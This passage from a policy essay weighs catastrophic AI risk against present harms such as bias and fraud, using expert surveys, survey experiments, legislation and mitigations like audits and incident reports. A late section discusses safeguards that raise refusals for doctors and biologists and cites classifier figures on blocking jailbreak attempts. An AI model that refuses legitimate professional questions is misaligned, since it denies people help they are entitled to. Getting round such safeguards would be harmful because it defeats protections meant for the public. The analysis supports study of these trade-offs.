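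Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities. Saeri and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for far larger disasters, including one with 800 million deaths. The lower probability does not make precautions a worse investment. If each death counts as a loss of just $1 million, L is $800 trillion, and the safeguards in the example would be worth their cost at a probability of one in four million a year. Nearly any precaution that does some good would meet that standard, so the calculation doesn't help anyone choose between them.

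The survey is therefore better evidence of what experts think governments should examine than of the true value of p. There was no consensus even on priorities. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared in only 26.8 per cent of answers.

### The precautionary principle

Some people apply the precautionary principle when the probability of harm is unknown. Under the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. AI developers do something similar when they add safeguards because they cannot rule out that a model is dangerous.

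The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance because precautions carry risks of their own. By his reasoning, the principle would forbid both advanced AI models, which might enable an attack, and a ban on them, which might prevent a medical discovery. He thought people found the principle useful only because they noticed some risks and overlooked others, but he accepted a narrower form of precaution against the most serious catastrophes. The Rio version largely avoids his objection, but it covers only cost-effective measures, and a government needs some idea of p and r to judge which measures those are.

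Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want stronger justification for "extraordinary" interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts people before harm has occurred, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration. By these criteria, a statute that requires developers to report incidents needs little justification, and an executive order against open-weight models needs a great deal. California's proposed shutdown power is somewhere in between, because legislators would have to pass it in the normal way but officials could then use it before anyone had suffered harm.

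These criteria cover the measure but not the size of the harm, which supporters of precaution care about most. A government could take both into account by demanding more evidence for more restrictive measures and less when the harm would be severe and permanent. Fairly weak evidence of danger would then be enough to require incident reports, but the government would need much stronger evidence to ban a type of model.

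### Rules that produce evidence

The dispute over "evidence-based" AI policy is partly about which kind of rule is being considered. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it can be a reason to adopt process rules, because these can produce the missing evidence.

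They list 15 goals for such rules, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these by February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom had each adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

They also argue that a government that relies only on existing evidence will neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what they can easily measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, for example, but the model may still associate the group with subtler stereotypes that are harder to detect. AI companies also fund or employ many of the researchers. In earlier debates over tobacco and climate change, industries used calls for more proof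 to delay regulation.

One of their main targets is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 others. Bommasani and his co-authors wrote that policymakers should pursue "highly committal" policy only for risks that meet a high evidentiary standard. They proposed research on the marginal risk of AI and a plan matching possible policies to different conditions in society. They also called for evaluations, incident reports and monitoring.

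Casper and colleagues consider the proposals too vague and fear that companies could use similar arguments to justify delay. They also complain that five of the 17 people who wrote the article had ties to companies that regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose those ties. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument, but they do not show that it is wrong.

The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors reserve their high standard of evidence for highly committal policies, and a duty to report incidents is not one of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise recommends several kinds of policy that generate evidence, because the science of evaluating AI is still immature. The remaining disagreement is mostly about restrictions, such as whether a government should limit the release of a model while it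 waits for that evidence.

Process rules also have drawbacks. Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork practically negligible compared with the dangers. This is plausible for registering a model, but less plausible for an independent risk assessment, which takes specialists' time and may expose trade secrets. Developers also worry that the information they disclose will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not avoid knowing what it consumes.

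Legislators can decide in advance how to act on the evidence a government collects, much as Anthropic originally did with its if-then commitments. For example, they could require outside audits once a model reaches a certain level of ability. People who disagree about whether a model will ever reach that level can still agree on what should happen if it does. But such an agreement is useful only if the threshold is clear and legislators keep to it. AI companies have already weakened some of their own commitments under competitive pressure.

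### Preparing without a reliable forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They centre policy on resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. Their later essay recommends defending against biological attacks by improving the screening of synthetic-biology orders, tracking access to dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps in these defences. These steps would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

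They are much more sceptical of nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They think restrictions would give at most a few months to improve defences, because open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones. They also think a single breakthrough in cheaper training could defeat the whole approach.

Resilience is a weaker answer to harm that is too fast or too complete for anyone to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that some of the resilience measures they favour, such as promoting open models, might make a superintelligent AI system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. Resilience also needs public money and cooperation between many organisations, and they admit that the US government has a poor record on both. If a government rejects restrictions in favour of resilience but does not fund it, it is in effect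 waiting to act.

*Radical Optionality*, which also appears on the website of LawAI, a legal research group, assumes a real possibility that AI will change society within ten years at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, it favours starting now to build the government's capacity to respond, which would keep more options open later.

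Someone can reject that forecast and still want the government to hire technical experts, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Granting legal powers is more contentious than hiring experts. A government with the authority to restrict AI models may use it for purposes other than safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor fear that powers created for AI would permanently expand government control over what people may build and publish. Legislators could reduce that danger by giving each power an expiry date, so that the government has to justify it again with newer evidence.

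## Whether attention to future risks comes at the expense of present harms

A government that hires experts to prepare for future AI systems could have spent the money on enforcing discrimination law. Some researchers think that governments and journalists have neglected the victims of existing harms in this way since 2023. Their distraction argument has four premises:

1. Public attention, legislators' time and money for dealing with AI harms are limited.
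2. Talk of catastrophe attracts a large share of them.
3. Present harms therefore receive less than they otherwise would.
4. This serves the companies that cause the present harms.

The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talk of catastrophe.

### The case that talk of catastrophe is a distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked together on a well-known critique of large language models, replied on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

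Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell listed three harms that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development did not address. Companies exploit workers and take other people's data to build their products. Synthetic media reproduces oppression and damages the information people rely on. Power is also concentrated in a few people, which makes society less equal. The four thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" hid these harms, because people who treat an AI system as an agent overlook the company that built it. They wanted laws that make developers disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted gig workers, artists and migrants subject to automated border controls to have a say.

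Gebru and her three co-authors blamed longtermism, a moral view that gives great weight to the distant future, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harm. A longtermist can argue that a small chance of extinction matters more than large harms today, because extinction would prevent all later lives.

Alex Hanna, also of DAIR, and Bender went further in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, accusing corporate laboratories of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They argued that AI tools already contribute to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care. According to Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, Bender also thinks talk of doom helps AI companies by making them seem much more powerful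 than they are.

Some critics of the letter objected more to how it described AI's risks than to the risks it chose. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* said that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety were all risks, but not in the way the letter implied.

Later papers applied the argument to governments. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the harms and risks in them into 14 categories. It describes a "visibility gap" between this research and international policy, and argues that the UK's Bletchley summit and a G7 process on AI gave priority to speculative catastrophes. The review shows that many researchers were studying present harms, so the neglect it alleges is by policymakers. The Bletchley Declaration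 partly supports this claim, since it called fairness and privacy critically important but set an agenda for frontier risk.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, claims that governments misallocate money, that dominant firms escape antitrust and privacy rules by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and that the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He does not measure these effects. He also counts "300M+ jobs at risk" as a current impact, although it is a forecast.

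### The complaint that nobody speaks for future victims

Other people argue that governments neglect catastrophic risks because those risks have no victims yet. A woman who loses her savings to a voice-cloning scam can complain to her bank, a newspaper or her representative in Congress, but the people who might die in a future attack cannot, because nobody knows who they are. An official who prevents the attack will probably get no credit for it.

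*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by the philosopher Huw Price, replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Price thinks the editors overlooked the basic risk-management principle that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He asks why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

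Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, can make his case without showing that a catastrophe is likely, as long as his opponents have not shown that one is improbable enough to dismiss. But his principle only establishes that a risk deserves attention, and a finance minister also needs to know how much to spend on it and where the money should come from.

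### What survey experiments found about public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second and third premises on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and short introductions about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

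Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and severity, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third experiment included all three questions. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested, and a dash means the researchers reported no estimate.

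| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the drop of 0.42 points in Study 2 fits the distraction argument. It was less than 5 per cent of the scale's range and narrowly missed significance after adjustment for multiple comparisons (p = 0.051). It did not recur in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every harm instead of one from each category. The adjustment matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Without it, three or four effects would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per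 cent level even if none were real.

The first study gave some support to the opposite claim, that fear of one danger spreads to others. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) had used this claim to dismiss the distraction argument. But the effect was smaller in Study 3 and no longer significant after adjustment, so the experiments do not establish the claim.

Participants in all groups rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of both as about equal.

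These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or misinformation. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because the control group had probably already seen many such headlines in 2023. The rating scales also let participants give every harm a 9, whereas a legislature has limited time and must choose which bills to work on.

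*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against the idea that future risks distract individuals from present harms, but don't show how attention to those risks affects official agendas, funding or regulators' attention. If the public worries more about immediate harms but governments still set up institutes for frontier risks, officials must be responding to something other than public opinion, such as expert advice or security concerns.

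### Why Britain and the United States cut work on bias

When British ministers founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to loss of control over AI. In February 2025 they renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

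Of the changes in Britain and the United States, this one best fits the distraction argument, because a public body stopped working on an existing harm but kept working on potential catastrophes. However, ministers also gave it a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and images of child sexual abuse. These harms already exist, so ministers were separating security from fairness rather than present harms from future ones.

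In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025. That order had dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, but had also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In April, Trump issued an order giving low priority to cases about unequal effects. Under his AI Action Plan, released in July, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, while CAISI was to work on national-security risks from frontier models.

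The administration justified these changes by arguing that liability for unequal effects pushes employers to take race into account, and that AI systems should be free of ideological bias. Neither reason concerns catastrophic AI risk. The administration was also playing down that risk when it made many of the changes, which is further evidence that attention to future risks did not displace attention to present harms. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

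Work on weapons and cyberattacks probably survived because officials could present it as national security. Work on bias had no such protection, and the administration opposed its aims. The administration would probably have made the same cuts even if no one had warned of catastrophe. Some work on bias continues, since federal agencies must still assess the civil-rights effects of high-impact systems.

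### How legislators divided their time

Laws on both present harms and future risks have spread since 2023. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from large models. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a law on frontier models, and two weeks later a law on companion chatbots that includes protections for children. Congress passed the Take It Down Act that year but no comparable law on frontier models. Illinois, New York and Connecticut have acted on discrimination in hiring.

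*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) used the 2024 veto and President Biden's order on AI to argue that politicians had not abandoned present harms. Neither example holds up well, because Trump revoked the order in the month the paper appeared and California has since adopted a law on frontier AI. The paper's broader point still has support, because California passed laws on both present harms and future risks in the same session.

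Several setbacks for discrimination rules also had other causes. Colorado repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination after xAI sued, not because legislators wanted to focus on future risks such as biological weapons. The EU's postponement of its duties for hiring tools fits the distraction argument better, because its rules against potential catastrophes, the duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, had applied since August 2025. However, the reported reason for the delay was worry about overregulation.

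The number of laws is only a rough measure of attention. New York City's law on hiring tools would count as action on bias, although the city barely enforced it for two years.

### Why rising budgets do not settle the question

Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI-ethics organisations and steady or growing public interest in their subject as evidence that concern about distraction is overstated. But spending on present harms can rise and still be lower than it would have been without spending on future risks. Suppose a foundation spent $20 million on bias research last year and planned to spend $26 million this year, but then starts a $10 million programme on catastrophic risk and spends only $23 million on bias. Its spending on bias research has grown by 15 per cent, but is $3 million less than planned, a loss of 30 cents for every dollar spent on the new programme. If the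 $10 million had come from a donor who would otherwise have funded cancer research, the programme would have displaced no bias research.

Public money raises the same problem. In 2023 British ministers gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2024 they announced £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. This ten-to-one ratio is weaker support for the third premise than it appears, because regulators also pay for AI work from their ordinary budgets, and the two sums do not show what ministers would have given them without the institute. To find that out, a researcher would need the regulators' AI spending before and after 2023 and some record of what ministers had planned.

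Both sums are very small compared with the industry's investment. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023, and £100 million is about half of one per cent of that. Both complaints can therefore be right, because work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks may each be underfunded relative to AI development.

Qazinform's *AI is advancing faster than expected*, which summarises Stanford's AI Index for 2026, reports that recorded AI incidents rose from 233 to 362 in a year, while developers' reporting on responsible-AI tests "remains spotty". Developers continue to publish performance results. For their staff, the main alternative to measuring bias may be improving the next model rather than studying extinction risks.

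### Whether companies benefit

The fourth premise is partly about motive. Swoboda and colleagues doubt it because industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. They also think a company would be taking a considerable risk if it frightened people on purpose, because frightened voters may demand stricter rules. (One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter.)

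Events since then have partly confirmed this. Concern about catastrophic risk led to SB 53, and the July 2026 breach led to California's lawsuit against OpenAI and proposals for an emergency shutdown power. Companies have also openly fought rules on present harms. xAI went to court over Colorado's discrimination law and Minnesota's ban on nudification software.

The critics have a better case about the content of the rules. In the summer of 2023, AI companies answered concerns about serious risks with voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender called toothless. Frontier developers still set their own risk thresholds, so attention to catastrophe has given companies a large part in writing the rules. But this is not unique to catastrophic risks, since the rules on hiring tools in New York City and the EU also leave much to companies' judgement.

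Bender argues that talk of extinction makes a company's products look impressive. If she is right, that is a reason to look for evidence about the danger that doesn't come from the companies, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

### Researchers who reject the division

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the problems are connected. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone separated four research choices that the two labels confuse: whether to study present or much more advanced AI systems, whether to look at immediate or distant effects, whether to prefer well-understood or uncertain problems, and whether to concentrate on extreme outcomes. Neither label describes research on how today's recommendation software might gradually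 weaken democracy, because it concerns present systems but distant, uncertain and possibly extreme effects. Prunkl later became one of Swoboda's co-authors.

Others have looked for specific connections between present harms and future risks. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes plausible ways existing AI systems could increase dangers that people already worried about. For example, AI systems might spread false information that leads people to refuse a vaccine during a pandemic. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against defining AI safety as mainly concerned with catastrophe, and proposes a definition with no sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms.

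People's worries often do not fit the two camps. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reported on a panel of experts in late 2026. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained there that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, but her own concern was that AI could cause catastrophic failures in nuclear operations. Bengio, who takes extinction seriously, warned about the concentration of power, one of the three harms that Gebru and her colleagues said the open letter ignored.

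These proposals address only part of the distraction argument. Gebru and her colleagues objected both to the focus on hypothetical harm and to who was choosing the priorities. They warned against leaving decisions to technology executives or to academics who depend on the industry's money. A joint research programme funded by the same companies would not meet the second objection, however evenly it divided its budget between present harms and future risks.

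*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares founding texts from DAIR, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction, and from the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes most regulation. It concludes that all three outlooks narrow the options governments consider, because people who expect extinction favour central control, enthusiasts reject regulation, and some critics treat reform as futile. The paper studies only one text from each group, so its conclusions may not apply to everyone who shares that group's outlook. Gebru and her colleagues, for example, asked for specific regulation in 2023.

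### The Stanford AI100 report

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project in which an international panel answers the same twelve questions every five years. Its third report, chaired by Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, appeared on 10 November 2026. One of its twelve main findings, as listed in Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026), is that risks people once saw as science fiction are now emerging "while existing ethical concerns require ever more attention". According to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the report covers fraud, fake intimate images, jobs and the Hugging Face breach.

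Some of the panel's evidence on present harms is less certain than its evidence on emerging risks. Infobae reports that the panel attributes to AI much of the 26 per cent rise in US internet crime losses in 2025. The FBI recorded $893 million in AI-related losses. Even if all of these were new, they would explain only a fifth of the rise of about $4.3 billion, though AI's share could be higher if many victims did not realise it was involved.

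The evidence on jobs is mixed. By June 2026, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI already does part of the work was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed jobs. Anthropic found slower hiring of young people in such occupations but no higher unemployment, and a Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours. By comparison, investigators had detailed records of what the AI agents did in the Hugging Face breach, although experts disagree about what it means for the future. A government that funded work strictly by the strength of the evidence would therefore sometimes put an emerging risk ahead of a harm classed as existing.

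The panel also found that AI is changing billions of lives while the public has had little say in how companies develop and use it, and it urged people to treat the direction of AI as a collective decision. Gebru and her colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2023. Infobae cites a Pew survey in which 56 per cent of experts, but only 17 per cent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

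## Measures that address both kinds of risk, and measures that conflict

A government does not have to choose between reducing present harms and reducing future risks if one measure does both. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts how often this happens. The experts rated 27 measures that developers of large general-purpose models could take against four risks: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful bias and discrimination, disruption of critical sectors, and damage to democratic processes.

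The researchers took the measures from a literature review. They recruited people who work on AI safety, infrastructure, democracy, weapons or discrimination, and asked how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk. At least 91 per cent of participants thought each measure was technically feasible. The table shows the share who agreed, strongly or somewhat, that a measure would effectively reduce the risk from weapons and the risk of bias.

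| Measure | Weapons | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% | 70% |
| Independent audits before release | 87% | 79% |
| Risk assessments before release | 86% | 78% |
| Screening of questions and answers | 84% | 66% |
| Advanced model access for vetted outside researchers | 82% | 80% |
| Whistleblower protection | 75% | 70% |
| Restrictions on what a model can do | 75% | 33% |
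| Selection and cleaning of training data | 71% | 66% |
| Checks on customers' identity | 70% | 39% |
| Advanced information security | 66% | 36% |
| Safety drills | 63% | 34% |

Audits, risk assessments and outside access did well on both kinds of risk because they can be used to look for any kind of problem. The measures with the widest gaps between the two mostly limit what a model can do or who can access it. For example, removing a model's knowledge of viruses makes it less useful to an attacker but doesn't protect an older job applicant from age discrimination.

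Some measures that did well on both kinds of risk involve different work for each. When curating training data, for example, a developer might add data about underrepresented groups to reduce bias, and remove dangerous material to reduce the risk from weapons. A developer that did only one of these could still truthfully claim to have curated its data.

Of the 27 measures, 25 got more support as ways to reduce weapons risks than as ways to reduce bias. Part of the reason may be that the list covers only what model developers can do. It leaves out the most direct check on a hiring tool, which is for the employer to compare selection rates.

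These percentages measure opinion, and the study did not test whether any measure reduced harm. Each participant accounts for 1.3 percentage points, so the difference between 79 and 80 per cent is one person. Only six participants (7.9 per cent) worked in industry. Three of the study's researchers, including the lead author, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk.

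The survey also asked participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it. New York City's bias audits met only the first of these conditions, and only for some employers. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most initiatives to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary. The ratings are therefore better evidence of which measures deserve a proper trial than of what those measures achieve now.

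### What guidance recommends most often

In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, reports that the largest groups were testing and auditing (127 measures) and risk management (125), followed by data governance (57) and monitoring after release (50). Few measures concerned alignment, which means making a model's behaviour match human goals and values. The frequency of a measure in guidance does not show that it is effective.

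The researchers warn that these counts do not show how important a measure is or how many organisations use it. NIST's generative AI profile and a British government document supplied 373 of the 831 measures, or 45 per cent, so the totals largely reflect what two governments chose to list. The survey of 76 experts is also one of the 13 documents, so the review does not independently confirm the survey's results.

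The review's categories are also broad. For example, "red teaming" can mean many ways of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and experts disagree about who should do it. The researchers found so many activities under the heading of risk management that an organisation could do almost anything about AI risk and claim to be managing that risk.

Many of the measures were also listed without stating which risk they addressed, so the review cannot show how many serve both bias and weapons. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), one of the 13 documents, is more useful here because it links sources of risk to specific measures. The MIT AI Risk Repository's project *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) sorts more than 1,000 governance documents by criteria including the risks and organisations they cover.

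### Incident reports

Incident reporting had the most support against weapons, but its support was 21 points lower against bias. A likely reason is that one event can reveal a dangerous ability, while discrimination usually shows only across many decisions.

A reporting system that covers both existing harms and emerging risks has to collect reports of individual events involving weapons or loss of control, including near misses and attempts that a safeguard stopped. For discrimination, it also needs regular totals of how many people in each group an AI system selected or rejected.

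A threshold that applies to each incident separately, like SB 53's, misses small harms that recur. For example, if a hiring tool used by 200 employers wrongly rejects five extra older applicants a year at each one, that adds up to 1,000 people a year, but no employer sees more than five. Only the developer or a regulator could add up the cases, and only if the employers send in their figures.

Who should see a report depends on what it contains. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards should go only to the developer, the regulator and other companies with the same weakness, because publishing it would help attackers. People rejected by a biased tool need to know about the bias so that they can challenge the decision. Most participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted AI companies to disclose publicly when they exceed a risk or capability threshold,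 and to inform key stakeholders. A company can do this without explaining how to exploit the model. Participants did not agree on what else a company should do when it exceeds a threshold.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers both kinds of harm. For high-risk systems, it includes deaths and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. A developer can report both to the same authority. Discrimination is harder to notice than to report, because the developer has to look at group totals to see it.

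### Independent audits

Independent audits had the highest average support across the two risks. But an auditor looking for bias needs very different material from one looking for dangerous abilities.

Few firms could audit a model well for both bias and help with weapons, because the two audits need different resources. Checking for bias requires records of real decisions and the backgrounds of the people they affected. Deployers hold these records, so an audit of a general-purpose model before release will miss bias that arises only in a particular use. Testing whether a model can help with weapons requires specialists, a secure place to work and a version of the model with its safeguards reduced.

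The same rules on independence can apply to both kinds of auditor, because both may fear losing work if they displease the companies they audit. California's agencies have suggested that officials assign auditors. A law could also require auditors to send their results directly to a regulator, so that companies could not hide bad results.

An early version of SB 813, California's new law on independent organisations that check AI developers, would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but if the certifier was too lenient, people harmed by a certified developer's model would also have lost their claim. AB 1405, another Californian bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register makes it harder for a bad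 auditor to keep finding clients who don't know its record, but it does not prove that an auditor is competent.

### Reducing damage after a capability has spread

Audits and incident reports mostly help people who can still change the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) covers what society can do once an AI capability is widely available. The paper calls this adaptation and defines resilience as society's capacity to adapt.

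They argue that controls on models will become less effective for two reasons. First, training gets cheaper, so more organisations can build a model with a given ability. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Second, safeguards fail because users find ways around them, developers leave them out, and thieves or insiders can leak the model.

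Adaptation can break the chain from use to damage at three points. Bernardi and colleagues use the example of a criminal who writes deceptive emails with AI to steal a company's secrets:

- Avoidance makes the attack harder or less attractive, for example by keeping employees' contact details private.
- Defence makes it less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files.
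- Remedy reduces the damage after a theft. False documents among the real ones, for instance, make the stolen files less useful.

Modest improvements at each point can outweigh a large increase in attacks. In a made-up case, criminals send a company 1,000 deceptive emails a year, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $20,000, so the company loses $400,000. The criminals then use AI to triple the number of emails. If nothing else changes, the loss rises to $1.2 million. If the company halves both the success rate and the cost of each success, it loses $300,000, less than before the criminals used AI.

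The same scheme applies to discrimination in hiring. Penalties discourage employers from using untested tools, human review can catch a wrong rejection before it takes effect, and compensation reduces the loss afterwards. According to Bernardi and colleagues, much of the work on less advanced AI systems already takes this form, whereas work on more advanced systems concentrates on the models. People preparing for future risks could therefore learn from guidance on existing harms, which has had to address tools already in wide use.

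Bernardi and colleagues illustrate their scheme with election manipulation, cyberattacks and gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, but they do not claim that the specific measures they suggest would work.

### Outside access and dangerous abilities

Outside researchers can find bias that a developer missed, and the 76 experts gave advanced access for vetted researchers almost equally high ratings as a measure against bias and against weapons risks. But every additional copy of a powerful model, and every version with reduced safeguards, creates another chance of theft or misuse. An outside laboratory that isolated its tests poorly could cause another breach like the one at Hugging Face.

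The usual compromise is controlled access for vetted outsiders, which is one of the 23 types of measure in the MIT review. It works better if the level of access matches what the researcher is studying. Someone who studies whether a model rates otherwise identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's name needs thousands of ordinary answers, and can get them with every safeguard on. Only researchers who test for dangerous abilities need a version with the safeguards off. However, the developer usually does the vetting, so it can turn away a critic and cite security as the reason.

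### Monitoring and privacy

A developer that reads users' conversations can catch someone who spreads a dangerous request over many harmless-looking questions. It also collects medical worries, business plans and confessions from people who are doing nothing dangerous. Once the company has stored these conversations, others may demand them. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted to preserve possible evidence. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

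Data-protection law suggests a compromise. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company should collect no more personal data than it needs for a stated purpose and should delete the data when that purpose ends. A developer could have software screen every conversation, let staff read only the flagged ones, and delete the rest soon afterwards. This would limit the loss of privacy, but investigators who learned of an attack a year later could reconstruct less of what happened.

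Privacy protections can also hinder work on bias, because auditors need to know which group each person belongs to. The EU AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data is not enough. They must restrict access to this data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

### Refusals and legitimate questions

Bernardi and colleagues point out that removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder bioterrorists, but could also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease. Safeguards often cannot distinguish between these groups because both ask the same questions.

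The increase in refusals caused by safeguards can look small on average. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that a set of classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around its model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent in an automated test. On a sample of ordinary conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the company ran the test itself, and an average doesn't show whether the extra refusals fall mostly on one group. If biologists and doctors sent 1 per cent of all requests and received all the extra refusals, the model would refuse an additional 38 per cent of their requests.

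Exemptions for vetted researchers solve only part of the problem, because a university laboratory can probably obtain one more easily than a doctor in a small clinic, who may need an answer that night. Developers could help by publishing refusal rates for different professions and setting a deadline for exemption decisions. Better defences against outbreaks would also help, because developers could safely answer more questions if a mistake would do less damage.

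### Open release and recall

Anyone can test an open-weight model for bias without the developer's permission, and can keep testing the same version for years. An audit of a closed model may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. Bernardi and colleagues add that open release encourages innovation and spreads decision-making power more widely. They also note that people have already used open-weight models to make non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse images.

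A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, and even a limited release can become permanent. In 2023, someone leaked Meta's Llama model online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request.

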